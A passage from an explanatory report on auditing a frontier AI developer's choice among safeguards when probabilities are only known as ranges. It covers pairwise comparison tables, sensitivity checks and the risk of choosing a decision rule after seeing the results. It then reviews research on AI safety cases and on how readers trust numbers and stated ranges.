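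| Monitoring, identity checks | −0.02 | 1.45 | 0.29 |
| Monitoring, screening | −0.07 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Monitoring, blocking | 1.35 | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| Identity checks, screening | −0.05 | −1.10 | never |
| Identity checks, blocking | 1.37 | −1.53 | 0.48 |
| Screening, blocking | 1.42 | −0.43 | 0.60 |

"Never" means at no point within the range. The other thirteen pairs are incomparable, but some only barely. For example, monitoring trails identity checks by at most 0.02 and can lead by as much as 1.45. Printing the largest lead in each direction lets a board distinguish such a pair from the filter and weight protection, where either could be far ahead.

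### What the auditor should test

After checking the arithmetic, the auditor should move the bounds slightly and see whether the finding of incomparability still holds. In the example, one past case accounts for 0.02, so moving each bound by 0.04 is equivalent to reclassifying two cases for each bound.

| Range for p | Maximality keeps | E-admissibility keeps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 to 0.74 | all except blocking | filter, weights, monitoring | monitoring |
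| 0.28 to 0.70 | filter, weights, monitoring, screening | filter, weights, monitoring | monitoring |
| 0.32 to 0.66 | weights, monitoring, screening | weights, monitoring | monitoring |

The choice of monitoring stays the same under both changes, but the list of safeguards ruled out does not. An auditor could therefore accept the choice and still ask the developer to qualify its statement that identity checks are ruled out.

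The net benefits need the same check, and the choice is much more sensitive to them. As the specimen notes, raising the estimate for screening by 0.05 units would change the choice. Lowering the estimate for monitoring by about 0.06 units in both states would also change it. The auditor should ask the drafter to tell the board that the choice between monitoring and screening was close.

The auditor next checks whether the developer left a safeguard off the list. An omission can stop a poor option from being ruled out. If the filter were left off, nothing on the list would beat blocking at every p, and blocking would be the best safeguard when p is above about 0.68. An omission can also change the final choice. If the list had included a split of 20% for protecting weights and 80% for monitoring, the specimen's own rule would have selected the split, provided that benefits scale with spending.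 If it had included holding the model back for a year, with the payoffs invented earlier, the rule would have selected that by 2.30 to 2.28. The auditor can ask for early drafts of the list, or ask engineers who have not seen it to write their own.

Incomparability may also come from a lack of evidence that the developer could have obtained cheaply. The filter remains on the list only because so many past cases are unclear. Tracing two of them to skilled attackers would lower the upper bound to 0.66 and rule the filter out. A developer that wanted the filter would have a reason to leave those records closed, so the auditor should find out whether anyone asked to reopen them and what reopening them would have cost. But even learning p exactly is worth at most 0.46 units to this developer, so it could reasonably decline a study that cost more.

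Finally, the auditor should check whether the developer changed its decision rule midway. With the same numbers, Gamma-maximin and minimax regret select screening, the best-case rule selects protection of weights, and the specimen's rule selects monitoring. Someone who had seen the results could therefore get any of the three by choosing the rule to match, and the final document would not reveal this. The auditor can exclude this possibility only by checking a dated copy of the rule that the developer could not have altered. If the developer has a good reason to change its rule, such as discovering that the money can be split, it should record the reason and report the results under both rules.

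### What current guidance offers

Four recent works on safety cases and risk management for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) cover parts of this task, but none appears to allow for incomparable options.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, ask how confident a reader should be in a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They use Assurance 2.0, a method in which the analyst first checks the logic of the argument, then gives each basic claim a probability and combines these into a probability for the main claim. If a claim depends on n components with confidences c₁ to cₙ, there are two ways to combine them:

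- the product, c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ, which assumes that the components are independent;
- the sum of doubts, 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)], which gives a lower bound.

Barrett and colleagues try both methods on a small part of a published safety case, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. They assign illustrative confidences to the claim's seven components, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main steps. The product is 20%, and the sum-of-doubts result is below zero, which they round up to 0. To reach 95% for the whole claim, every component would need about 99.3%. They expect this to be very hard, and a complete safety case has many more components. A more thorough case can also score worse, because each added claim adds some doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts adjust the results by hand, but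 the adjustments are subjective and make two assessments hard to compare.

Part of the difficulty comes from wanting a single number. A drafter who cannot defend independence could report a range instead. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions behind the sum of doubts, but the sum gives a lower bound on confidence in the whole claim without it, because the chance that at least one component fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The whole claim also cannot be more probable than its least probable component. Seven components at 99.3% therefore give a confidence between 95.1% and 99.3%, however their failures are related. In the illustrative case, the range is from 0 to at most 60%, which includes the product of 20%.

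They also mention Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an analyst assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. It distinguishes not knowing whether a claim is true from believing it is false, and it is the closest to a credal set of the methods they discuss. But all these methods measure confidence in one claim at a time, so the drafter has to turn incomparability into claims that an auditor can check, such as "No listed safeguard is better than monitoring at every p from 0.28 to 0.70." The pairwise table is the evidence for that claim.

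The auditor can also directly use the part of their method that deals with *defeaters*, which are doubts that might undermine a claim. The team that wrote the safety case looks for defeaters first, then colleagues who did not work on it, then outside reviewers. A claim affected by a defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, until someone resolves the defeater or the developer accepts it as a remaining doubt. The unopened attack records could reasonably be listed as a defeater. Barrett and colleagues know of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases and recommend developing them.

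*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case can use. One type of argument is comparative, for example that a new system is no worse than an existing one. This type does not suit incomparable safeguards. A developer that replaced protection of weights with monitoring could not claim that monitoring was no worse, because it is 0.60 worse at p = 0.28. The developer could instead claim that monitoring meets a fixed standard, such as an expected net benefit of at least 2 at every p. The paper also proposes a registry that would keep each approved version of a safety case. If the registry also accepted the decision rule on its own, before the analysis, it could supply the dated copy that the auditor needs.

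In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. In industries such as nuclear power, developers start the safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps what a company has already done. A finding of incomparability is especially open to this because it is consistent with buying any of several safeguards. Fixing the states and the rule while engineers are still designing the system would make it harder to write the analysis around a safeguard the company has already bought.

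*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys unsolved problems from planning to mitigation. To keep the scope manageable, it leaves out communication, monitoring, and recording and reporting, which is where a finding of incomparability would have to appear.

### How readers react to numbers and ranges

Many people worry that numbers make weak evidence look strong and lead decision-makers to act on it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants read fictional proposals, such as a raid to rescue hostages, with the chances given either in words ("likely") or as percentages (65%). They used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

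Percentages did not make people more willing to act. In a group of 199 officials who read only the hostage proposal, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while average support for waiting was 3.14 and 4.11, respectively. In the main group of 208 officials, the effect on support for acting was small and not statistically significant. The online participants were also less supportive when they saw percentages. These results are reassuring about using percentages, but the extra caution may not always be wise, since a board that waits for more information may leave the public exposed.

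The same researchers found, however, that officials who answered factual and forecasting questions in percentages had error scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven verbal terms, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The gap shrank to between 6% and 8% when Friedman and colleagues interpreted the verbal terms in two other ways, and there was no significant gap among the more accurate half of participants.

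A larger study gives less reason to prefer words. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and found similar overconfidence with words and with numbers. Statements that officials thought had a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. About two thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, so careful analysis may do better. Still, an auditor should suspect that bounds from expert judgement are too narrow. A short warning may help, since officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence had an average error score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who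 did not.

Neither study tested ranges, but *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that did, with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

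Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people who produced the number hardly changed with a range (0.03) and fell slightly with the sentence (0.21). In a further experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with or without a statement of its uncertainty. The range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

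In one experiment, printing a range beside a central estimate did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but printing the same range without a central estimate did. The developer in the example has a range for p but no central value it can defend. It should not invent one to keep readers' trust, but it can lead with numbers it knows, such as the 14, 15 and 19 cases behind the range. In another experiment, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. Readers may therefore not realise that 0.28 to 0.70 is wide unless the drafter explains beside it that the order of thirteen pairs reverses within that range.

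Newer studies mostly agree. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people in 12 countries a statistic about hospital care for COVID-19. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and an unquantified statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the unquantified statement significantly lowered trust in the source. A second experiment, with 2,309 people in the UK, included forecasts of deaths, which are closer to a developer's problem than statistics about the present. The range had no significant effect on trust there either. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Of those studies, 23 individually found no effect.

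The reason for the uncertainty may matter more than its size. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts lowered it by 0.12. A range from unclear records may therefore seem slightly more credible than one from a divided panel, but the difference is far too small to justify hiding a disagreement.

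These experiments all concern uncertainty about a single number or event, and most participants were members of the public. They give no direct evidence of how a board would react to learning that two safeguards are incomparable, or whether it would mistake this for a tie. A drafter can quickly check by showing the report to a few colleagues who have not seen the analysis and asking them which safeguards it rules out and whether they would switch to the filter if it became 0.1 units cheaper.
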